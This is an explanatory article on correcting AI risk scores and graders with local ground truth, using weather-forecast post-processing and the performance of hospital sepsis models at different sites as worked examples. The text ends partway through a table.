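# Correcting AI risk scores and grades against local ground truth

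## What can a statistical correction change?

A statistical correction is a formula that turns a model's output into a better estimate of the truth. Someone fits the formula to past cases where both the output and the truth are known, then applies it to new output without changing the model. Weather services use a method called model output statistics to correct their forecasts this way for each station.

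Many AI systems produce numbers that people use as forecasts or measurements. A risk classifier scores how likely it is, for example, that a patient has sepsis, a defendant will reoffend, or a post breaks a platform's rules. An AI grader is a language model that marks answers written by students or other models. Developers often build these systems on data from some places, and people then use them in others.

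A site is wherever an AI's scores or grades are used, such as a hospital, a court district, a platform, a school or a new kind of task. Its local ground truth is the outcomes or trusted human judgments recorded there, and its local labels are the individual cases for which that truth is known. Whether a site should use labels for a correction depends first on what a correction can fix.

### One classifier, two sites

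Two hospitals might use the same classifier, which either raises an alert or does not. It flags 80% of ill patients (a sensitivity of 0.80) and leaves 90% of healthy patients unflagged (a specificity of 0.90). The hospitals differ only in the base rate, the share of patients who are ill.

At the first hospital, the base rate is 20%, so 200 of 1,000 patients are ill. The classifier flags 160 of them. It also flags a tenth of the 800 healthy patients, which adds 80 false alarms. Of the 240 alerts, 160 (67%) are correct.

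At the second hospital the base rate is 2%. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill, and 16 of those trigger an alert. But 98 of the 980 healthy patients also trigger one, so only 16 of the 114 alerts (14%) are correct. A nurse who learned at the first hospital to act on every alert would be wrong here about six times in seven, although the classifier is the same.

In real systems too, a smaller share of alarms is correct when the problem is rarer. *AETHER* describes a smartphone video test for failing blood supply in transplanted tissue, with a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.89. In the study group, where 24% of patients had the problem, 71% of the test's alarms were correct. At a more ordinary base rate of 5%, about 29% would be. The drop is worse for weak detectors of rare things. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (2025) assessed three commercial tools for spotting AI-generated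 images of western blots, a common laboratory protein test. If one image in 200 were fake, about 1% of the images flagged by the best tool would be fake.

### Ranking and meaning

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 before anyone sets a threshold for alerts. Two separate properties of these scores matter. Discrimination is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match observed frequencies. If they are well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.30 will be ill.

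The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose five patients score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third are ill. The ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

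Two other measures are based on how close each score came to the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference. For the five patients it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 5, or 0.166. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For these patients it is 0.48. Lower is better for both, and log loss grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches 100% probability.

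Both are proper scores, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. If the true risk is 30%, a forecast of 0.30 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.10 and 0.50 both have a worse expected score of 0.25.

Neither measure shows which way the scores are wrong. For that, statisticians convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and fit a line:

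log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score

The calibration slope is b. Its ideal value is 1, and a lower value means the scores are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a equal to 0, patients who score 0.90 fall ill 75% of the time and patients who score 0.10 fall ill 25% of the time. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a positive value means the scores are too low overall. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* gives a typical example, using a score that predicts the chance that a patient in cardiac arrest regains circulation. In Chiayi City, Taiwan, the intercept was +0.71, so the true odds were about twice the stated odds. The slope was 0.90, and its margin of error included 1.

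Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into groups by score and averages the gap between mean score and observed frequency, weighted by group size. Suppose 80 patients average a score of 0.10 and 15% of them are ill, while 20 patients average 0.70 and 50% are ill. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.08. ECE is easy to interpret but can mislead. It depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and a model that gives every patient the base rate has an ECE of zero even though its scores can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

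### Why a correction leaves the ranking alone

The standard corrections for a single score are strictly increasing, meaning that a higher original score always gives a higher corrected score. They can therefore change every patient's probability without changing how patients rank. AUROC depends on the scores only through this ranking, so it does not change, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*.

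A good AUROC is therefore no evidence of good calibration. Dividing the five patients' scores by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but raises the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.395 and the log loss from 0.48 to 2.05. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart attack model whose risk estimates are 20 times too low. A patient with a 40% risk would be told 2% and would go without preventive treatment, even though the model's discrimination would look fine.

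Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined scores from ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used scores for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and then recalibrated them by fitting the log-odds line above.

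| Measure | Original scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log loss per woman | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Correct decisions at a 10% threshold | 79% | 69% |

An intercept of 0.81 means the true odds were 2.25 times the stated odds, so a woman with a stated risk of 20% had a true risk nearer 36%. The correction removed that error, but Van Calster and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same women, which guarantees the perfect intercept and slope and exaggerates the other gains.

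In the last row, recalibration moved more women above the 10% line that doctors often use to choose more extensive surgery, so the model missed fewer cancers but flagged many more benign tumours. The result looks alarming because counting correct decisions treats those two mistakes as equal, whereas a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. With that weighting, the decisions were about as good after recalibration as before, so patients gained almost nothing at this threshold even though the probabilities were more accurate.

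Some corrections are small exceptions to the rule about ranking because they have flat stretches that give different scores the same value, and these ties can lower AUROC. Afrin and Shihab found that a staircase-shaped correction lowered the average AUROC from 0.611 to 0.589 across hundreds of transfers of AI graders from one task to another.

To improve the ranking, a correction needs information that the score lacks. For example, a model might give every patient a 20% risk in a hospital with two wards of equal size, where the true risks are 5% and 35%. The model is perfectly calibrated for the hospital as a whole, but its AUROC is 0.5, and no formula applied to the score alone can raise it. A correction that also uses the ward raises the AUROC to 0.73, but it is then a small prediction model itself.

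### Three ways for a site to differ

Let X be a case's inputs and Y the truth about that case. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of Y for any given X stays the same. For example, a model that predicts ten-year heart risk from age and diabetes status might be built in general practice and then used in a diabetes clinic. The clinic has a different mix of patients, but under covariate shift a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk in either place.

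Under label shift, the base rate changes but the inputs typical of ill and healthy people stay the same. The two hospitals above are an example if illness looks the same in both.

Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift, is a change in what a given input implies about the truth. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which patients with the same features have different outcomes.

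*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a model with the right probability for every input stays calibrated under covariate shift, though its discrimination can rise or fall. In the diabetes clinic, for instance, every patient has diabetes, so it no longer helps the model distinguish between them. Under label shift, AUROC, a measure of discrimination, stays fixed but calibration is lost. Under conditional shift, neither calibration nor discrimination is guaranteed to hold.

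The theory has been only partly tested. It implies that AUROC should vary more between settings for models that predict future outcomes from present causes than for models that diagnose a disease from its effects. In 1,170 validation studies of heart disease models, van Amsterdam found about eight times as much variance in AUROC for the predictive models, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data contained no calibration figures. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured calibration on 30 medical imaging tasks. As they made the classes more unequal, calibration error grew and AUROC held steady. They produced the shift by resampling their own test images, so the results show the effect of pure label shift but not how often it occurs in real hospitals. Butler and colleagues think mixtures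 of shifts are the norm in healthcare.

### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

A new site has plenty of inputs and scores from its first day, but few or no outcomes. Afrin and Shihab give a very short proof that fitting the correction from the inputs alone cannot work without further assumptions.

If every case at a site looks identical and gets the same score, the share of positive cases could be one quarter or three quarters. The unlabelled data would be the same either way, so any correction based on them alone must return the same probability. A corrected probability of 0.25 would be right if the share is one quarter, but off by 0.50 if it is three quarters. Returning 0.50 gives the smallest worst-case error, since it is off by 0.25 either way.

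That example is deliberately simple, but richer data do not remove the problem. At the first hospital, the classifier raised 240 alerts per 1,000 patients, and 67% of them were right. If a new hospital sees 114 alerts per 1,000 patients and the alert is the only input available, the count is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift. Under label shift, the base rate must have fallen to 2%, and 14% of the alerts are right. Under covariate shift, fewer patients have the warning signs but the signs are as predictive as before, so 67% of the alerts are right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one of these shifts will be wrong under the other.

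Letting a model give a set of possible answers instead of one does not solve the problem of missing local labels either. The set can come with a guarantee that it contains the truth, say, 90% of the time. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) shows that if this guarantee must hold at a site without labels or assumptions, the average set must, in the worst case, include at least 90% of all possible answers. In a ten-way classification, that is an average of at least nine classes.

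A hospital can sometimes reasonably use assumptions in place of labels. If it knows that it faces pure label shift and knows its own base rate, it can multiply the odds behind each score by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For an alert at the second hospital, odds of 2 to 1 become 2 × (2/98) / (20/80), or 0.163, which is a probability of 14%. Under label shift, this is correct and requires no individual labels. But if the shift was really covariate shift, the same step would assign far too low a probability to alerts that are right 67% of the time. To know which shift it faces, a hospital needs labelled cases or solid knowledge of how the two sites differ.

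### Each score or the average

People correct model output for two purposes that are easy to confuse. A doctor deciding whether to treat one patient needs that patient's score to be right. A school district estimating the share of essays that meet a standard needs only that share to be right. Machine learning researchers call the first task calibration and the second quantification.

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that if scores are perfectly calibrated on a set of cases, their mean equals the share of positives in that set. The average then needs no separate correction.

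The reverse is not true, because a grader's mean score can be accurate even when its individual scores are far off. Suppose an AI grader gives 500 answers a 0.25 chance of being correct and another 500 a 0.75 chance, but 75% of the low-scoring answers are correct and only 25% of the high-scoring ones are. The mean score is 0.50 and half the answers are correct, so the grader is exactly right about the batch as a whole, even though each score is off by 0.50 from the share of answers with that score that are correct.

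Correcting an average requires only an estimate of the average gap between scores and truth, which a random sample of locally labelled cases can provide. To correct individual scores, we also need to know how the gap changes from low scores to high ones, so there must be enough labelled cases across that range.

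## How do weather services correct their models?

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and computes one value per cell for each variable, such as temperature or wind speed, while a weather station measures conditions at a single point. In the 1960s, the main US model had grid points 381 km apart. HRRR, a current US model, has a spacing of 3 km, but Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vernier* that a cell of that size can still contain a valley that fills with cold air or a ridge where the wind speeds up.

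A thermometer on the valley floor will therefore often read lower than the forecast for its cell. The terrain doesn't change, so the error recurs, and a formula fitted to past forecasts can remove much of it. Models also have sources of error unrelated to the station. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) lists errors in the starting conditions, errors at the model's boundaries, and poor treatment of processes smaller than a cell. These produce both systematic and random errors, and a correction can remove only the systematic part.

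Early weather models forecast pressure patterns and winds high in the atmosphere, but not the next day's maximum temperature near the ground. So the first corrections had to translate the models' output into local forecasts as well as remove its errors.

### Building a MOS equation

Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry developed model output statistics (MOS) at the US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, in the late 1960s. Dallavalle describes the procedure in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*.

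To correct a model, developers first save its forecasts every day and match them with what each station later observed. They must also check the observations, because station reports have sometimes left out the amount of rain or described unrealistic weather. Dallavalle considers this quality control critical to the success of Model Output Statistics (MOS).

Developers then define exactly what they want to predict. For rain, they chose whether at least 0.01 inches would fall at the station within a 12-hour period. The equation has the form

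Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

where Y is the estimate of the local weather and each X is a predictor. Most predictors are model forecasts, interpolated from the grid to the station. Others include the station's latest observation and the time of year. The regression sets the coefficients to minimise the mean squared error over the archive.

A model supplies far more possible predictors than a regression can safely use, so developers choose among them by forward screening. They first pick the predictor that explains the most variance in the observations, then keep adding whichever one explains the most of the remaining variance, until they reach a set number of predictors or the next gain is too small.

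Suppose the model's temperature forecast explains 80% of the variance in observed temperature, yesterday's temperature explains 70%, and forecast cloud cover explains 15%. The temperature forecast is the first choice. Yesterday's temperature may then add only one percentage point, because it mostly repeats the same information, while cloud cover adds four. Cloud cover would therefore be the second choice, although it is the weakest predictor on its own.

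A second predictor can fix errors that an overall adjustment would miss. Neilley and Hanson, in *Are Model Output Statistics Still Needed?*, give the example of a model that is too warm on sunny days and too cold on cloudy ones. If the error is 1°C each way, the equation could be

temperature = −1 + model temperature + 2 × cloud cover

with cloud cover running from 0 to 1. A forecast of 20°C becomes 19°C under a clear sky and 21°C under full cloud. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the model's average error is zero, so subtracting the average error would change nothing.

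For a yes-or-no event such as rain, developers code the outcome as 1 or 0, and the equation estimates the probability of the event. If the equation is a straight line, it can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Developers later predicted whether precipitation would be frozen with an S-shaped logistic curve, which stays between 0 and 1.

Weather services fit separate equations for the warm and cool halves of the year and for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). Then they test the equations on data they didn't use for fitting. For the first national rain forecasts, they fitted equations to the winter of 1969–70 and tested them on the next winter. They also used these tests to help choose the number of predictors, settling on about 10 for maximum temperature and 12 for rain.

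MOS rain forecasts were good enough that, in January 1972, the MOS map replaced the one that forecasters at the national forecasting centre had been drawing. Glahn reports in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, his own history of the early years of numerical weather prediction (NWP), that the MOS rain probabilities beat the centre's in a one-year test. They were about as good as local forecasters' probabilities, except in the first forecast period.

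### Perfect prog

An older method, perfect prog (short for "perfect prognosis"), fits equations that relate observations to one another. One equation might relate rainfall at a station to the pressure patterns observed above it at the same time. To make a forecast, the developer puts the predicted pressure patterns into the equation as if they were perfect.

Glahn describes a test that William Klein published in 1948, before weather services relied on computer models. Klein related five-day rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the upper air. His method picked the right rainfall category about two-thirds of the time with observed maps, but only about a quarter of the time with maps that forecasters had drawn in advance. The relation between the upper air and rainfall was useful, but it did not account for errors in the forecast maps.

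MOS makes that allowance by fitting the equation to the model's own past forecasts. Suppose temperature at a station always departs from normal by the same amount as the air above it, so perfect prog finds a coefficient of 1. The model's forecast of the upper-air departure has an independent random error with half the variance of the true departure. A regression on the forecasts then gives

coefficient = true variance / (true variance + error variance) = 1 / 1.5 = 0.67

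If the model forecasts air 6°C warmer than normal, perfect prog predicts a station temperature 6°C above normal, while MOS predicts 4°C above normal and has a mean squared error a third lower. Model errors grow with lead time, so the best coefficient shrinks, which is one reason to fit each lead time separately.

Perfect prog needs no archive of model forecasts, and developers can switch to a better model without refitting anything. The Weather Bureau did this in March 1970, and its temperature forecasts became about as accurate as those made by the national centre's forecasters. In Glahn and Lowry's early tests, MOS was only as accurate as perfect prog for maximum temperature. MOS still became the standard for day-to-day forecasting, even though a model upgrade can make its equations outdated.

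### How many cases does a station need?

For wind, Glahn and Lowry considered about 200 cases per station enough to give each station its own equation. With one forecast a day, that takes slightly more than one six-month season. They wanted single-station equations for rain too, but had too little data, so they pooled all the stations and fitted one equation for each forecast period. Stations still received different forecasts because the model's output differed from place to place, but the same output gave the same chance of rain at every station.

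The wind forecasts also began with pooled equations. The developers had only a few months of data when the forecasts went into service in June 1968, and they used the same simple equations for 105 stations. Two years later they had enough data to test single-station equations at 10 stations. These equations were at least as accurate as the official airport forecasts, and the Weather Bureau adopted them in July 1970.

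A regional equation falls between one equation per station and one for the whole country. To draw regions for rain, developers grouped stations where it rained about equally often when the model predicted high humidity. The same model output therefore had roughly the same meaning across each group, which limits the conditional shift within it. As the archive grew, developers made the regions smaller.

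Another compromise puts local information into a pooled equation. For snow, developers estimated the conditions at each station under which frozen and liquid precipitation were equally likely. They then fitted one equation for all stations, using the difference between each forecast and those local conditions as a predictor. This required fewer reports from each station than a separate equation would, but only about 186 of some 234 stations had enough to estimate the local conditions.

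A short record also limits how complicated an equation should be. Neilley and Hanson fitted corrections for 80 US cities to 100 days of forecasts from 2003 and tested them on about 50 later days. They compared two steps, subtracting the model's average error and adding a regression with about 35 candidate predictors.

For temperature forecasts up to eight days ahead, the raw model had a typical error (root mean square) of 2.96°C. Subtracting the average error reduced this to 2.76°C, but an ordinary full regression increased it to 3.13°C. For wind, subtracting the average error made forecasts slightly worse, while adding the regression cut the error from 2.14 to 1.93 m/s.

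With so many candidate predictors and only 100 days of data, the temperature regressions probably fitted some chance patterns. The study also left out seasonal averages, which Neilley and Hanson expected would have helped considerably. The study is therefore weak evidence against MOS with long records, but it shows that a more detailed correction can do harm when data are scarce.

### Correcting the uncertainty as well

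Weather services now run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble. Its spread should indicate how uncertain the forecast is, but it is often too narrow. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, examined two-day forecasts for Germany from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Ranges that should have contained 96% of observed temperatures contained only 58% at the stations used for fitting.

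Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) corrects the average and the spread together. For temperature, it gives a normal distribution with

mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

For example, the fitted values might be a = −1, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 1.5. If the ensemble has a mean of 12°C and a variance of 1, the corrected forecast has a mean of 11°C and a variance of 3.5. The range that should contain the temperature 90% of the time changes from 10.4–13.6°C to 7.9–14.1°C. The corrected range widens when the ensemble members disagree more. For wind speed, developers often use a normal distribution cut off at zero.

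Developers usually fit the four numbers by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For any temperature, the forecast gives a probability that the observation will be no higher, and the Brier score measures the error in that probability. CRPS, a proper score, adds up these errors over all possible temperatures. In Lakatos's study, fitting EMOS separately at each station raised the share of observed temperatures within the 96% range from 58% to 97%.

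### Places without observations

A separate equation for each station works only where there are past observations. To test corrections for places without them, Lakatos fitted equations at about 70% of the German stations and tested them at all the stations. For each station left out of the fitting, Lakatos used the equation from the fitted station, or group of stations, with the most similar forecasts.

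The table shows how much each method improved CRPS over a simple neural network that used the same two inputs, the mean and spread of the ensemble. A negative value means the method did worse than the network.

| EMOS equations | Temperature, observed stations | Temperature, unobserved stations | Wind, observed stations | Wind, unobserved stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per station | +14.7% | −4.5% | +26.8% | −27.1% |
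| One per group of similar stations | +3.3% | −0.2% | +3.1% | +0.7% |
| One for all stations | +1.4% | +2.5% | −1.2% | 0.0% |

The single-station equations were by far the best at the stations where Lakatos fitted them, but the worst when used at other stations. For wind, using another station's equation was worse than making no correction. Two stations can have similar forecasts but different errors, and there is no direct way to detect the difference without observations.

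The pooled temperature equation also needed much less history because every station contributed cases. Lakatos fitted it to the previous 30 days, compared with 450 days for the single-station equations.

Adding information such as altitude and other weather forecasts changed how the methods ranked. Neural networks then gave the best temperature forecasts at unobserved stations, while EMOS equations for groups of stations were best for wind. No method was best in every case, so the choice depends on the quantity being forecast and the local data available.

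### Do AI weather models still need correcting?

AI weather models learn to forecast from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Most are trained on analyses, which are gridded estimates of the weather that combine observations with a conventional model. A model trained this way can reproduce the analyses' errors, and it still lacks information about conditions at individual stations.

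Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, tested whether Australia's existing correction system would work unchanged on ECMWF's AI model, AIFS. For each grid point and lead time, the system adjusts the forecast by the average error over the previous 30 days, then recalibrates the probabilities.

The test covered about 16 weeks of temperature, humidity and wind forecasts at 569 stations. The correction generally reduced errors about as much for AIFS as for physics-based models. In some cases the gain was equivalent to shortening the lead time by more than a day.

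Some bias remained because the system corrects forecasts towards a gridded analysis that has its own errors. If the analysis is 0.5°C too warm at a station, a forecast that matches it will be too warm by the same amount. Bias also changed with lead time. Trotta and colleagues suggest that the 30-day window may be partly responsible, because the latest ten-day forecast that can be checked is already ten days old. The season and the model's errors may have changed since it was issued.

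Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, corrected wind forecasts directly against station observations. They compared ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles at 9,246 stations worldwide over 79 days in late 2025, and fitted EMOS at each station to the previous 60 days. Before correction, both ensembles had a worse CRPS than a simple forecast made from the station's 50 most recent wind observations, but after correction both beat it up to 11 days ahead.

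The correction also nearly removed the difference between the two models. The raw AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. After EMOS, the physics-based ensemble's advantage was statistically significant only for the first four days and on day 15. Part of the original gap may have come from grid size, since the AI model used cells of about 30 km and the physics model about 9 km. ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026, so the exact ranking may no longer hold.

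Some newer AI models learn from station observations during training. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model with a component trained to predict temperature and humidity at thousands of stations. It uses information such as each station's elevation and can forecast for any location.

At airport stations not seen in training, WeatherNext 3's short-range temperature forecasts had a CRPS (an error score for probabilistic forecasts) up to 30% lower than its predecessor's and 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Forecasters usually adjust temperatures for the difference in height between a station and its grid cell. This adjustment made almost no difference to WeatherNext 3's station forecasts, so the model had already learned to correct for height. The competing forecasts had received the height adjustment but no MOS correction, so this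 test does not show whether WeatherNext 3 beats a well-corrected conventional model.

Shah and colleagues made that comparison for North America. They fitted a simple form of MOS to HRRR, with a separate line for each station and part of the day, using records from 2017 to 2025. They tested it on January to September 2026 against WeatherNext 3 and their own AI model, Vernier, which learns from station observations to correct HRRR and add local detail. The table gives mean absolute errors. Dew point is a measure of humidity.

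| Forecast | Wind speed (m/s) | Temperature (°C) | Dew point (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRRR, uncorrected | 1.91 | 1.67 | 2.57 |
| HRRR with MOS | 0.68 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| WeatherNext 3 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| Vernier (ensemble average) | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.52 |

For wind, a straight line fitted at each station did about as well as Vernier and cut WeatherNext 3's error in half. Shah and colleagues explain that a station's surroundings act as a fixed multiplier on its wind. If trees block half the wind reaching a sensor, halving the forecast fixes most of the error. WeatherNext 3 was not trained on station wind readings, so it could not learn these effects.

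Temperature and humidity errors depend more on the day's weather, and both AI models beat MOS on these two quantities. However, this version of MOS used only HRRR's forecast of the quantity being corrected. Adding cloud cover and other predictors might have narrowed the gap. Shah and colleagues also did not apply MOS to WeatherNext 3, so the table does not show how much a local correction could still improve that model's forecasts.

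AI has therefore not removed the need for correction, though training a model on station data can make part of the correction in advance. This training still requires a great deal of local ground truth. Shah and colleagues assembled about two billion hourly temperature readings from 59,535 stations.

### Why weather suits the method

Forecasters can check a two-day forecast against the measured temperature two days later, and a 60-day window gives them about 60 cases for each lead time. A court may have to wait years to learn whether a defendant reoffended.

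Weather services can also collect ground truth with little extra work. Automatic stations record the weather whether or not anyone plans to correct a forecast, and one reading can test every forecast for that place and hour. Checking a content filter or an AI grader takes more work, because someone usually has to read the post or mark the answer.

Each wind or temperature reading also shows how large the forecast error was. A diagnosis gives only a yes or no, and most may be no. In the hospital with a 2% base rate, a sample of 200 patients would contain only about four ill patients. Weather services face the same difficulty with rare events. When Glahn's laboratory had too few cases of low cloud to fit an equation for each station, it pooled the cases across stations.

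Finally, a forecast does not change the weather, but a sepsis alert can prompt treatment that prevents the outcome it predicted.

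## Do risk classifiers stay accurate at a new site?

Hospital sepsis alerts are a good test of whether risk classifiers stay accurate at a new site, because hundreds of US hospitals use the same few models and one model's performance can be compared in many places. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treated early. Researchers have found problems with ranking, calibration and the usefulness of the alerts, and a model can have one of these problems without the others.

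### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. This version was a regression that used the same coefficients at every hospital and rescored each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a popular sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported in 2021 that its AUROC was only 0.63. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those alerts were right. Random alerts would have been right about 7% of the time, because about 7% of patients had sepsis. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and its calibration was poor.

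The two AUROC figures measure different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

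A test cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) also supports this explanation. The test used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis, and the original model's AUROC was 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. So the move to Michigan may explain only part of the drop. The model might also have done badly at Epic's own test sites if sepsis had been defined there as it was in Michigan.

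The timing of the model's data made it look more accurate than it was. A later Michigan study covered about 77,000 patients. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) explains that some of the information the model used entered the record only after doctors suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC in this study was 0.62 overall but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers kept only scores from before treatment began. The model had partly been detecting the doctors' own suspicions, which does not help a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis.

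The two Michigan studies also show how the base rate affects alerts. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, point out that the studies used the same threshold and found almost the same AUROC, but 12% of alerts were correct in the first and 8% in the second. The base rate was 6.6% in the first study and 4.9% in the second. That difference alone would have lowered the share of correct alerts from 12% to about 9%, which is most of the drop.

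### One model in nine hospitals

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model's first version at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. The model ranked patients by sepsis risk less accurately at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's figures from the study's researchers.

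| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

Hospitals A and B account for most of the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC. The correlation is −0.80 across all nine hospitals and −0.21 without those two.

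A higher base rate alone would not lower AUROC, because label shift does not change how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it. The more likely cause is the kind of patient these hospitals treat. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. On a cancer ward, for instance, many patients without sepsis also have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests.

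Recalibration would do little for hospital A, because the AUROC would still be 0.54. The scores barely separate patients with sepsis from the rest, so an accurate recalibration would have to give most patients a risk close to the hospital's average of 12%. Those probabilities would hardly help a doctor choose whom to examine first.

### Epic's other risk scores

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's tools, covering over 2.3 million patients. The tools predict whether patients will develop sepsis, deteriorate in hospital, return after discharge, die within a year or so, or miss an appointment. The table compares the pooled AUROC with Epic's own figures.

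| Epic tool | Tests pooled | Pooled AUROC | Range across tests | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Deterioration | 15 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Readmission | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

The deterioration score stayed accurate at new sites on average, with a pooled AUROC almost equal to Epic's figure. Its worst result came from a group of 500 COVID patients, and the readmission score's worst came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics by drip or injection outside hospital. In both cases, the researchers had applied a general score to an unusual group.

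The sepsis average comes from only 11 tests, all of the model's first version. Nine are from the hospitals in the table above, and the other two are the Michigan studies. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that hospitals can fit its current sepsis model to their own data.

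Most of the pooled studies gave no calibration figures, so the review cannot show how often the scores needed recalibrating. It does include a clear example of one threshold performing differently in two populations. In a general population of people over 65, a threshold of 45 on the end-of-life tool flagged 23% of those who died within a year and 2% of those who did not. Among patients whose cancer had spread, the same threshold flagged 63% of those who died and 30% of those who did not.

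Under pure label shift, each percentage would have been the same in both groups. They differed between the groups because cancer that has spread raises the scores of most patients, including those who live longer than a year. A hospital that adjusted the scores only for the higher death rate would therefore get the wrong probabilities.

### Did local training fix the sepsis model?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. Local training is a larger change than a statistical correction because it alters the model itself and can change how patients rank by risk. Epic recommends training on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

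Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Alerts that are right |
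|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

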